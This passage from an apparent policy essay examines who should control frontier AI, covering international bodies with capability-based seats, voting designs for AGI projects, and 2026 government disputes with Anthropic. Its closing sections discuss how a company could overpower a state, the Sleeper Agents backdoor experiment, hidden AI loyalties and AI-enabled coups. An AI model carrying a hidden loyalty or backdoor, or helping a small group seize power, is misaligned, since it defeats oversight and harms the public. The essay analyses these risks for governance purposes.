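Opinion is more divided on questions about people's own neighbourhoods and lives. When Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy, asked Americans in 2025 whether they would support a data centre near where they live, 44 per cent said yes and 42 per cent said no. In a Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten people said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives. They may have been thinking of switching off a feature on their phone rather than voting on a training run.

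None of these questions was about who should decide. A person can want strict rules and be happy to let experts or Congress write them. The polls also cover only Americans, and all predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether such rights can be made effective

In the bargaining model, people who cannot disrupt a decision have no minimum share. A sceptic can therefore say that a right to be heard is worth nothing to people who cannot enforce it.

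But people without chips sometimes have power. In Virginia, residents sued over a plan for one of the world's largest data-centre complexes. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning, without which the developers could not lawfully build, because the county had not given proper public notice. In November 2025 voters in Georgia replaced two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were an issue. Workers can also strike, though this gives them leverage only while employers need their labour.

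Customers can boycott a developer, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that leaving can replace having a say only in large, anonymous groups and when the message is simple. A company that loses subscribers learns that they are unhappy but may not learn why. Leaving also doesn't end anyone's exposure to a catastrophe.

These powers belong mostly to people who live where the decisions are made. A Bolivian who might be harmed by the run in Indiana cannot vote there, will struggle to find an American court that will hear her, and may have a government with no data centres or large market to bargain with. The neighbours' position is stronger but not secure, because an American town gets its power over land use from the state, and the state legislature can take it back.

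## How well it has worked to give seats to the most capable states

Several treaties since 1919 have reserved seats on international bodies for the states with the most industry, aircraft, nuclear technology or military power. The history of these bodies offers a rough test of the bargaining condition, that a decision holds only if those who could break it accept it. It shows whether strong states with seats stayed and obeyed, whether weaker states tolerated the arrangement, and whether seats were reallocated as some states grew stronger and others weaker.

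### Permanent seats on the Security Council

Article 23 of the UN Charter names five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia now holds), the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27, each of the 15 members has one vote and a decision needs nine. A permanent member can veto any non-procedural decision by voting against it. In a joint statement in 1945, the governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference defended the veto by arguing that nobody could expect a permanent member to act on something as serious as war because of a decision it had opposed.

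All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have stayed in the UN. Its predecessor, the League of Nations, did much worse, since the United States never joined and Japan, Germany and Italy left in the 1930s. But the permanent members' veto may not explain the difference. Japan, Germany and Italy also had permanent seats on the League's Council, where decisions normally needed unanimity, and Japan still left after the League condemned its conquest of Manchuria.

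Permanent members of the Security Council have also stayed in the UN without always obeying its rules. The United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq in 2003 without clear authority from the Council, and in 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Membership constrains these states little, because they can veto any use of force or sanctions against themselves. Weaker states have complained about this for decades but have hardly ever left the UN. Indonesia withdrew in 1965 and came back the next year.

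No state has gained or lost a permanent seat on the Security Council by growing stronger or weaker. An amendment to the Charter of the United Nations (1945) enlarged the Council from 11 members to 15 in 1965, but all four new seats were elected. The People's Republic of China replaced the government in Taiwan in 1971, and Russia replaced the Soviet Union in 1991. Both changes concerned who represented an existing member. An amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members, so France and the United Kingdom can each block their own replacement.

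### A vote for states that send troops

Article 44 of the Charter comes closer to the old claim that those who fight should be heard. Before the Council calls on a state outside it to provide troops, it must invite that state to take part in decisions about their use. Canada proposed the rule in 1945. According to a United Nations history of the drafting, the invited state would have a vote, on what the Dutch delegate called the principle of "no military action without representation". The right is narrow, because the Council would already have decided to use force and the invited state would vote only on how to use its own troops.

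Article 44 depends on Article 43, in which members promise to sign agreements to provide forces when the Council calls for them. No state has ever signed one. Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, traces the failure to 1947, when military chiefs from the five permanent members agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles but disagreed about what each country should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted contributions of equal strength and composition because it feared that unequal ones would favour its Western rivals. The other four wanted each country to contribute according to its resources.

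The Council has relied on volunteers ever since. In July 2024 none of the seven largest contributors to UN peacekeeping had a seat on it. According to the United Nations' record of its own practice, the Czech Republic once cited Article 44 as grounds for joining a debate about Liberia, where a decision would affect its troops. When the UN Security Council (2001) debated its relations with troop contributors, it invited 21 other countries to speak "without the right to vote". UN News' *Security Council boosts coordination with States contributing to UN peacekeeping* describes a resolution in which the Council then promised troop contributors more consultation.

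Under the original plan, a state would have given up some of its freedom to refuse to send troops and received a vote in return. States that volunteer troops keep that freedom and can negotiate before each mission, so the Council has less reason to offer them a vote. The UN also pays governments for the soldiers they send, which weakens their claim to a vote as a reward for sacrifice.

### Why the Soviet Union would not give up its veto

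In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and inspect countries for secret work. Any state that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

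The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto because it expected to lose the votes. Most UN members sided with the United States at the time, so without the veto a majority could have punished the Soviet Union whenever it chose. The order of events was also a problem, because Soviet leaders would have had to stop their own bomb programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had their weapons. They also had a good alternative to agreeing, since their scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949.

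The Commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan required Soviet cooperation. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes six years of almost fruitless debate before the UN dissolved the Commission in 1952.

Keeping the veto might not have saved the plan, since the Soviet Union also objected to inspections and to the American timetable. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version, thought the clause on the veto was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule, and the other states could go to war without the Council's permission.

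### Board seats for the most advanced nuclear states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, asked much less of its members. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. Under Article VI of its statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. It also designates the most advanced member from each region not represented among the ten. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the rest. In recent years 13 of the 35 seats have gone to designated members.

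The first American draft of 1955 gave even more weight to capability. Mayhew reports that it reserved ten of 16 seats for the main suppliers of nuclear material and technical help. Israel's government said that no major organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body. Denmark's government feared a new division of nations into unequal groups. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a colonial situation. Belgium, which produced uranium in the Congo, argued that the agency could not exist without producers and that they had a right to seats.

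India also proposed dividing the world into eight regions, and the final statute did so with small changes. That gave the leading country in each region a seat even if it was far behind the United States. India, one of the sharpest critics of awarding seats for capability, gained one this way. Combining capability with geography probably won more acceptance than any argument that the advanced countries deserved to govern.

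The leading nuclear states have stayed, although the United States suspended its participation for a few months in 1982 and 1983 over the treatment of Israel. Again, the rules place few demands on the strongest states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. Having a seat on the Board didn't stop India from testing a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor outside the IAEA's inspections, and India kept its seat afterwards.

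Members have mostly reallocated seats on the IAEA's Board by adding new ones. China joined the agency in 1984, twenty years after its first nuclear test. To make room for it without removing another state, members raised the number of "most advanced" seats from nine to ten, a change that took effect at the end of 1989 according to the IAEA's *Statute* (1956). The outgoing Board decides which states count as most advanced. Nearly four decades after the agency began, representatives of 61 countries met to discuss, among other things, a paper on the criteria, according to an IAEA report. In 1999 members agreed to enlarge the Board again, but Mayhew notes that the amendment was still not in force in 2026.

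### Industry, aviation and satellites

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, reserves ten of the 28 government seats on its Governing Body for states "of chief industrial importance". India protested at its exclusion from the original list and won a place in 1922. Some states left the ILO despite having reserved seats: Germany and Japan in the 1930s, and the United States from 1977 to 1980. A 1986 amendment would abolish the reserved seats, but at least five of the ten states that hold them must ratify it, and it had still not taken effect in 2025.

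In the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), states "of chief importance in air transport" have their own group of seats on the Council, but they have to win an election every three years. Russia lost its seat in 2022, after invading Ukraine and keeping hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft, but it remained a member of ICAO. Elections let other states remove a powerful country from the Council for bad behaviour, which none of the fixed seats allows. However, the Council then has to make rules without a country whose airspace many airlines would like to use.

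Intelsat, which ran a worldwide network of communications satellites, tied votes to investment. Under its interim agreement of 1964, the United States had about 61 per cent of the votes, and its share could not fall below half, however many countries joined. Other members disliked this, and a permanent agreement took effect in 1973. The new agreement based each member's investment on its use of the satellites and capped each member's votes at 40 per cent, with any excess split equally among the other members. As other countries used the system more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s.

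An important decision could pass with the approval of either at least four members holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three members, whatever their shares. Because of the second route, a member with 40 per cent of the votes could not block a proposal that nearly everyone else supported.

Intelsat was the best of these bodies at moving votes when circumstances changed, because a formula did it without a ratified amendment. It also kept its strongest member, the United States. But the Soviet Union set up a rival network, Intersputnik, and in 1984 the Reagan administration decided to let private American companies compete with Intelsat. The administration favoured competition in general, so the decision may have had little to do with the votes the United States had lost. The stakes were also much lower than in nuclear weapons, so a country could more easily accept being outvoted on the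 price of a satellite channel.

### Two designs for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents a work-in-progress design for an AGI project modeled on Intelsat. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Despite its chip factories, Taiwan would not be a founder, because including it might keep China from joining later.

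Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would have 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that obeyed the limits on training, half split equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. The United States could therefore take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

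The ban on votes for companies could let the United States meet the two-thirds rule by itself. If companies bought all 23 per cent and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. Only the founders' approval would then restrain it, and the draft treaty attached to the design mentions the two-thirds rule but not that approval. Small countries would have little influence whether or not company shares counted. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, and even India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get only about 0.9 per cent from the reserved shares if every country qualified.

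Members would share the cost and profits and be able to buy frontier chips. In return, they would not train models above 10²⁷ operations outside the project without permission. Countries that stayed out but obeyed the limit would get access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Those that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The United States might join for the money, foreign talent and secure supply of chips, and because the Netherlands or South Korea might otherwise withhold equipment.

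Forethought's proposal would give the smaller founders some enforcement power to back up their votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, every founder would have a switch that could shut the machines down, and decrypting the model weights would take two-thirds of the founders. The smaller founders would need this power because the American share of the vote is above half and has no cap, which makes the voting rules more like Intelsat's interim agreement than its permanent one. Forethought would replace the treaty within five years of AGI, but by then the country with the most control over AGI might see no reason to give up its majority.

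Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that support one another:

- National regulators would require risk assessments, and eventually permission, for training runs above a certain size.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries and companies followed them.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to countries that did not meet the standards.
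- The United States and its allies would share a public-private partnership to train frontier models.

Belfield considers several voting rules for the partnership, including unanimity, one vote per country, and the World Bank's mix of equal votes and votes based on financial contributions. He thinks the United States would accept none of them, because it might lose a vote or face deadlock. More likely, the US government would decide, and would inform and consult allies and companies. Their influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining and from the threat to leave. Belfield ranks this partnership above a private or purely national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

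Countries would join Belfield's institutions to get access to chips. That is a strong inducement for countries that import them, especially since chips go out of date within a few years. But it does nothing to make the United States obey, since American companies design most of the chips, and it gives China more reason to build its own. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the chip agreement would also divide countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not, a criticism Belfield acknowledges. His comparison with the IAEA suggests that progress could be slow too, since the agency did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding.

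### Votes weighted by compute

If an international body voted on large training runs and weighted votes by the AI compute on each country's territory, the United States would have 72 per cent of the votes, China 10 per cent and all other countries together 18 per cent. For simplicity, the table divides that 18 per cent among nine countries with 2 per cent each. It shows the smallest groups including the United States that could pass a decision, with and without a 40 per cent cap.

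| Rule | American votes | More than half | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 72 of 100 | US alone | US alone |
| Cap of 40, excess discarded | 40 of 68 | US alone | US and China, or US and three small countries |
| Cap of 40, excess shared equally | 40 of 100 | US and China, or US and two small countries | US, China and three small countries, or US and six small countries |

Discarding the excess American votes still leaves the United States with a majority, 40 votes out of 68, because the total shrinks too. Under Intelsat's method, which shares the excess equally among the other members, China would have 13.2 votes and each small country 5.2, so China and eight small countries could pass an ordinary decision against the United States.

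The United States would probably ignore such a decision or leave, since it would still have most of the machines. A two-thirds rule avoids this problem because the other ten countries have 60 votes, too few to pass anything alone. The United States could block a decision but not impose one. Adding Intelsat's second route, approval by all but three members, would remove this veto.

China would have no veto under any of these rules, although it has enough compute to undermine a worldwide cap on training. Weighting votes by compute therefore gives the United States more votes than it needs to protect itself and gives China too few to do so. If the only goal were to make the cap last, it would be better to give both countries a veto, as the UN Charter does for its permanent members.

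Sharing the excess equally also rewards countries for bringing in allies. If ten more countries with almost no chips joined, each of the 20 countries other than the United States would get 1.6 of the 32 excess votes. The newcomers would together have 16 per cent of the vote, more than China.

### What the record can show about companies

The history of these bodies supports a limited version of the bargaining argument. Strong states have usually stayed in bodies that could not force much on them, and the Baruch Plan failed when it would have required a strong state to accept punishment by a hostile majority. But there are few cases, and nobody can observe what the same states would have done without their seats. Strong states may also have stayed for other reasons, such as fear of nuclear war or the need for common rules in aviation.

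The record provides much less evidence about companies. In 1957 governments owned or closely controlled most of the nuclear technology that qualified them for seats at the IAEA. Private companies own most AI compute, so a government could hold a seat because of computers it does not run. Its promise to limit training would be effective only if it could make the companies comply.

Intelsat is the nearest precedent for a company with a vote. A private corporation, Comsat, invested for the United States and cast the country's votes, following government instructions on matters of public policy. A hyperscaler could represent its country in a similar way. But Congress created Comsat for this work, while today's hyperscalers operate in many countries and have their own businesses to protect. Comsat is therefore evidence that a company can vote as a government's agent, but it is not much evidence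 about companies that vote on their own behalf.

The ILO gives private interests votes of their own. Employers and workers each have 14 seats on its Governing Body, alongside 28 for governments. In 2012 the employers' group objected that the ILO's experts had read a right to strike into one of its conventions. The group refused to agree on which countries' cases the annual conference should examine, and for the first time the responsible committee examined none. The employers stayed in the organisation but used their place in it to stop supervision they disliked. AI companies with votes on an inspection body could do the same.

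## How compute differs from military force as a source of influence

The permanent members of the Security Council can fall back on their armies if negotiations fail. A company with a million AI chips has no such fallback. It can refuse to sell its services, but it cannot keep the police out of its data centres. The old argument that those who bear arms must be heard therefore applies to holders of compute only if compute can do at least some of what arms do.

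### Armies and clusters compared

| | Military force | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct coercion | Soldiers can kill, arrest and occupy | Chips can coerce only through software that attacks or controls something |
| People who must cooperate | Usually many thousands, under orders | A few thousand staff, plus suppliers |
| Owner and user | Normally the same state | Often different companies |
| Renting | Unusual, and risky for the employer | Routine |
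| Remote cut-off | Difficult, though modern weapons need software and parts | Easy for whoever controls the power, the network or the customer's account |
| Seizure | Requires defeating the troops | Requires a legal order and some police, then skilled staff to run the machines |
| Supplies | Fuel, food and ammunition, which an army can stockpile | Constant electricity, and new chips that mostly come from abroad |
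| Loss of value | Many weapons stay useful for decades | Chips work for years, but newer ones soon outclass them |

Compute comes closest to direct coercion when it is used for cyberattacks. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos, an Anthropic model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Miotti gives no details of the break-in, so it is hard to judge how much help the model had. Getting into a computer system is also easier than keeping control of it when its owners can disconnect it.

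Using military force requires the cooperation of far more people than using compute does. The United States has about 1.3 million troops on active duty, and if enough of them refused an order, nobody could carry it out. Anthropic uses more than a million H100-equivalents but has only a few thousand employees. Because chips cannot refuse orders, a chief executive needs the consent of far fewer people than a general does. Electricians, chipmakers and cloud technicians also have to cooperate, but most of them never learn what a particular training run is for, so they have little reason to object to it.

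Hired soldiers hold the weapons and can turn on their employer. Francesco Sforza commanded Milan's troops for pay, changed sides and made himself the city's duke in 1450. The owner of rented compute keeps the hardware and can lock the customer out, subject to the contract. A developer that rents its chips is therefore in a weaker position than a commander whose troops are loyal to him.

Working chips also lose their importance quickly, whereas the US Air Force still flies bombers built in the early 1960s. If the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, a country that has 10 per cent of it and stops buying will have 4.5 per cent after one year and about 2 per cent after two. To keep its influence, it must keep buying chips from suppliers who can refuse to sell.

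### Four properties that expose compute to the state

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because only a few firms supply it. They present these properties to policymakers as an opportunity, but the same properties are weaknesses for a company whose power rests on compute.

A large cluster is detectable because it fills a building the size of several football fields and uses as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But an owner might hide a cluster underground or inside a factory, and a photograph of a building does not show what its chips are computing.

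Compute is excludable because whoever holds the chips can shut out everyone else, including a hacker once the operator notices the intrusion. Governments have found it much harder to keep people from using an algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Officials who take control of a site can also shut out the chips' owner.

Officials can count chips and look up their speed, so a law can set a precise limit on compute. The EU's AI Act and the November chip rule both rely on this. An army's strength depends partly on morale and training, which are much harder to measure.

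The supply of compute is concentrated in a few firms. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. A government with influence over Nvidia can therefore reach nearly all of the company's customers at once.

A frontier developer's chips are at a few known addresses. Insurgents, by contrast, can hide rifles in farmhouses and buy ammunition from many sellers, and their enemies seldom know how many of them there are. Partly for these reasons, governments with much better equipment have often failed to defeat them.

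The state's advantage shrinks once training is over. Sastry and colleagues rate a trained model low for detectability and only medium for excludability, because people can copy it and run a single copy on relatively few chips. A government that wants to control a developer through its compute therefore has to act mainly before or during training. Even that may become harder, as Sastry and colleagues warn that developers might learn to spread training over many sites, and Miotti thinks better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

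### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government tested its power over a frontier developer twice in 2026. The first dispute was over what the military could do with Claude, and the best record of it is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two.

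On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat resembled conscription of a company. The court later pointed out that the two threats conflict, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

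Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* lists Amazon, Google and Nvidia among the companies that the ban on contractors would have forced to cut ties with Anthropic. Anthropic rents its chips mainly from Amazon and Google, so the government could have stopped its training runs by giving orders to those two companies.

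Anthropic had no comparable power over the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, although an official memorandum had claimed that it might. Once the department has a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

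Anthropic could still refuse to sign new terms or supply its next model, which worried the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said in March that the department had realised it was "dependent on this one provider". But the dependence was temporary. Hegseth allowed six months for a transition, the Treasury removed Claude within about a week, and OpenAI had already announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

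Anthropic's most effective defence was to sue. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The statute Hegseth had used covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and gave him no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The court also said the department was free to buy its AI from someone else, so the ruling protected Anthropic from punishment without giving it a say in how the military uses AI.

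Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company cannot alter the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

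The majority is right that a developer gains influence by deciding during training what a model will refuse to do, since those refusals remain when someone else uses the model. Arms makers have much less of this influence, because a rifle fires for whoever pulls the trigger. But the court treated the influence as a reason to exclude Anthropic, while the argument from enforcement power treats it as a reason to hear the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the ruling could reach much further, and that a logistics firm that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone might also count as a risk.

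The dispute is still in court. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California court's injunction against the first designation stands, and the department can use the second designation to tell contractors in writing to remove Claude from their work for the department.

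### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second dispute lasted 18 days and never reached a judge. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled them late the same day.

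The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies Amazon as the partner that found it. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon, whose discovery led to the ban. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. It also complained that the government had given it no specific details of the danger, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

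On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then, according to terms quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these models "and future models". This gave the government at least a consultative say over Anthropic's later releases without passing a law.

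An American export-control order barred Anthropic from offering its best models to its customers, though the company kept all the compute it rented. A wilful breach of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government approved. Gold quotes OpenAI's reply that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

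The government also had reason to settle because it wanted to use Mythos. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it in the spring, while the Pentagon was still trying to exclude Anthropic. Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the administration's AI policy, told Reason that Trump avoids fights with people who "can land a good punch back". The June order does not fit this theory well, because the Commerce Department froze Mythos two months after Anthropic announced the model and briefed officials on its abilities. The model's usefulness may have helped Anthropic settle quickly, but it didn't prevent the order.

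### Who can turn off the electricity

Both disputes were with the federal government, but state authorities can also stop a cluster by refusing it electricity. A pause on grid approvals for data centres, such as the one in Texas in 2026, blocks new clusters at the planning stage, so a developer may own the land and the chips and still be unable to switch the chips on. It doesn't affect clusters that are already running.

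Texas has also claimed some power over data centres in operation. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires data centres and other large users that connect after that year and draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid cut their supply in an emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts and gives nobody the right to judge how the chips are used. Using it to stop a dangerous training run would probably require new legislation, but the equipment to cut the power would already be in place.

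A developer can generate its own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but it then depends on a gas supply and turbine permits, so local officials can still constrain it. An army also needs energy, but it can store fuel, move to another source and, in wartime, take what it needs. A data centre cannot do any of these things well enough to outlast a determined government.

### Bitcoin, where computing power votes

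Computing power has worked as a vote in at least one large system, the digital currency Bitcoin. No bank keeps Bitcoin's accounts, so the thousands of computers that hold copies of its ledger need a way to agree on which payments came first. In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, rejected voting by internet address because a cheat could acquire many addresses. Nakamoto called the alternative, voting by computing power, "one-CPU-one-vote" (a CPU is a computer's main processor).

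Computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds a block of payments to the ledger and earns new coins. A miner with 10 per cent of the computing power therefore adds about 10 per cent of the blocks. Everyone treats the chain of blocks that took the most work as the true record.

Nakamoto also calculated a dishonest miner's chance of ever catching up with the honest miners from z blocks behind. If the dishonest miner has a share q of the computing power and the honest miners have a larger share p, the chance is (q/p)^z. With 30 per cent of the power and six blocks to make up, that is (0.3/0.7)⁶, or about 0.6 per cent. A miner with more than half of the power is certain to catch up eventually, and can then reverse its own payments or keep other people's out of the ledger. It still cannot spend coins that belong to someone else, because users' software rejects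 any block that breaks the rules, however much computation went into it.

In 2017 this limit helped decide a dispute about how many payments a block could hold. In May, 58 companies, including miners with more than 80 per cent of the computing power, agreed on a plan called SegWit2x. Its first part was SegWit, a change to how blocks store data, which took effect in August. The second part would double the size limit for blocks in November. Existing software would reject the larger blocks, so users would have to install a new version. Many users refused, as did most developers of Bitcoin's main program.

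Miners who went ahead anyway would have split off a second currency and earned their rewards in it. In early November a block paid 12.5 bitcoins, worth about $87,500. Futures traders valued the proposed new coins at much less. If the new coins had sold for a fifth of bitcoin's price, a block would have earned about $17,500 for the same work. On 8 November the plan's leaders cancelled the change, saying they had not built enough agreement.

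Miners had more success at blocking changes. SegWit originally needed support from 95 per cent of blocks, and miners held it up for months. Then some users announced that from August they would reject blocks from miners who did not support it, which made blocking riskier. The failure of SegWit2x shows that miners could not use computing power to impose a rule that the people who gave the currency its value would not accept. It is only partial evidence of users' power over miners, because some of the companies that had signed the agreement also withdrew.

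Governments had power over miners as well. China had nearly half of the world's mining power in the spring of 2021 and then banned mining. The world total fell by about half within weeks but recovered by the end of the year, as machines moved abroad and miners elsewhere expanded. Bitcoin kept working throughout. Reason quotes Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets about American surveillance in 2013, advising programmers to build systems without "a head that the state can point a gun at". Bitcoin as a whole has no central operator for a state to threaten, although states can still coerce individual miners.

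A frontier training run is easier to stop than Bitcoin because it needs thousands of chips working closely together, usually at one site. Owning AI chips also gives a developer no votes, because no generally accepted rule counts chips as votes. A developer with most of the world's compute would still need paying customers and the tolerance of governments, unless its models became so capable that it needed neither.

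### Whether a company could overpower a state

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, thinks models might become that capable. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other, but she expects a lead of that size to matter much more if AI begins to do AI research, because each improvement would speed up the next. If AI made research ten times as fast, and one company reached this point three months before its rivals, it would make as much progress in those three months as it used to make in two and a half years.

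Cotra describes two ways in which such a lead could become power over a state. In one, the company sells its AI to the government. Police and soldiers come to depend on it, because nothing else can defend them against attacks by advanced AI. If the company has trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the government is relying on something like foreign double agents. In the other, the company keeps its best AI for its own use and rapidly develops weapons that threaten the US military.

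In the Pentagon case, which bears on the first route, Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered, but an AI with a hidden loyalty would need no further instructions from its maker. Before using each new Claude model, the department and its cloud providers give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests might miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the experiment does not show that any company has given its models a hidden instruction.

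On the second route, much depends on how quickly the lead grows. AI researchers would still need compute for their experiments, and new weapons would need materials, factories and testing. All of this would take time, during which the government could cut off the company's electricity or order its cloud providers to lock it out. Judging by the June order, the government would have little trouble stopping the company if the decisive progress took years, but if it took weeks, officials might not understand the danger until it was too late.

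Officials would also have to know what the company had. In June they learned of the weakness in Fable's safeguards because Amazon had been able to use the model. Nobody outside the company could give such a warning about a model it kept to itself. Cotra's first proposal would help by requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that rivals and governments could defend themselves with it. Her second would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop an executive from secretly changing this. Outside inspectors would have to check both.

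The first proposal has an obvious drawback: even a model too dangerous to release would have to go on sale, and criminals could buy it. Cotra considers a third option, keeping several companies at the same level, but doubts that it would work well. A close race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe, and nobody could keep them precisely level.

One reader replied to Cotra that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, than to lose to them. The reader found that worrying too, because the executive would control how the most advanced AI behaves. The events of 2026 fit this prediction better than a company takeover. In both disputes the government made the threats, and it gained some influence over Anthropic's releases.

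In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could seize power with AI in three ways. The head of a government or an army might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone might build secret loyalties into AI that others then adopt. Or a few people might get exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. A president is better placed to use the first method, and a company the second. They recommend that governments buy AI for important systems from several independent suppliers, and that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties.

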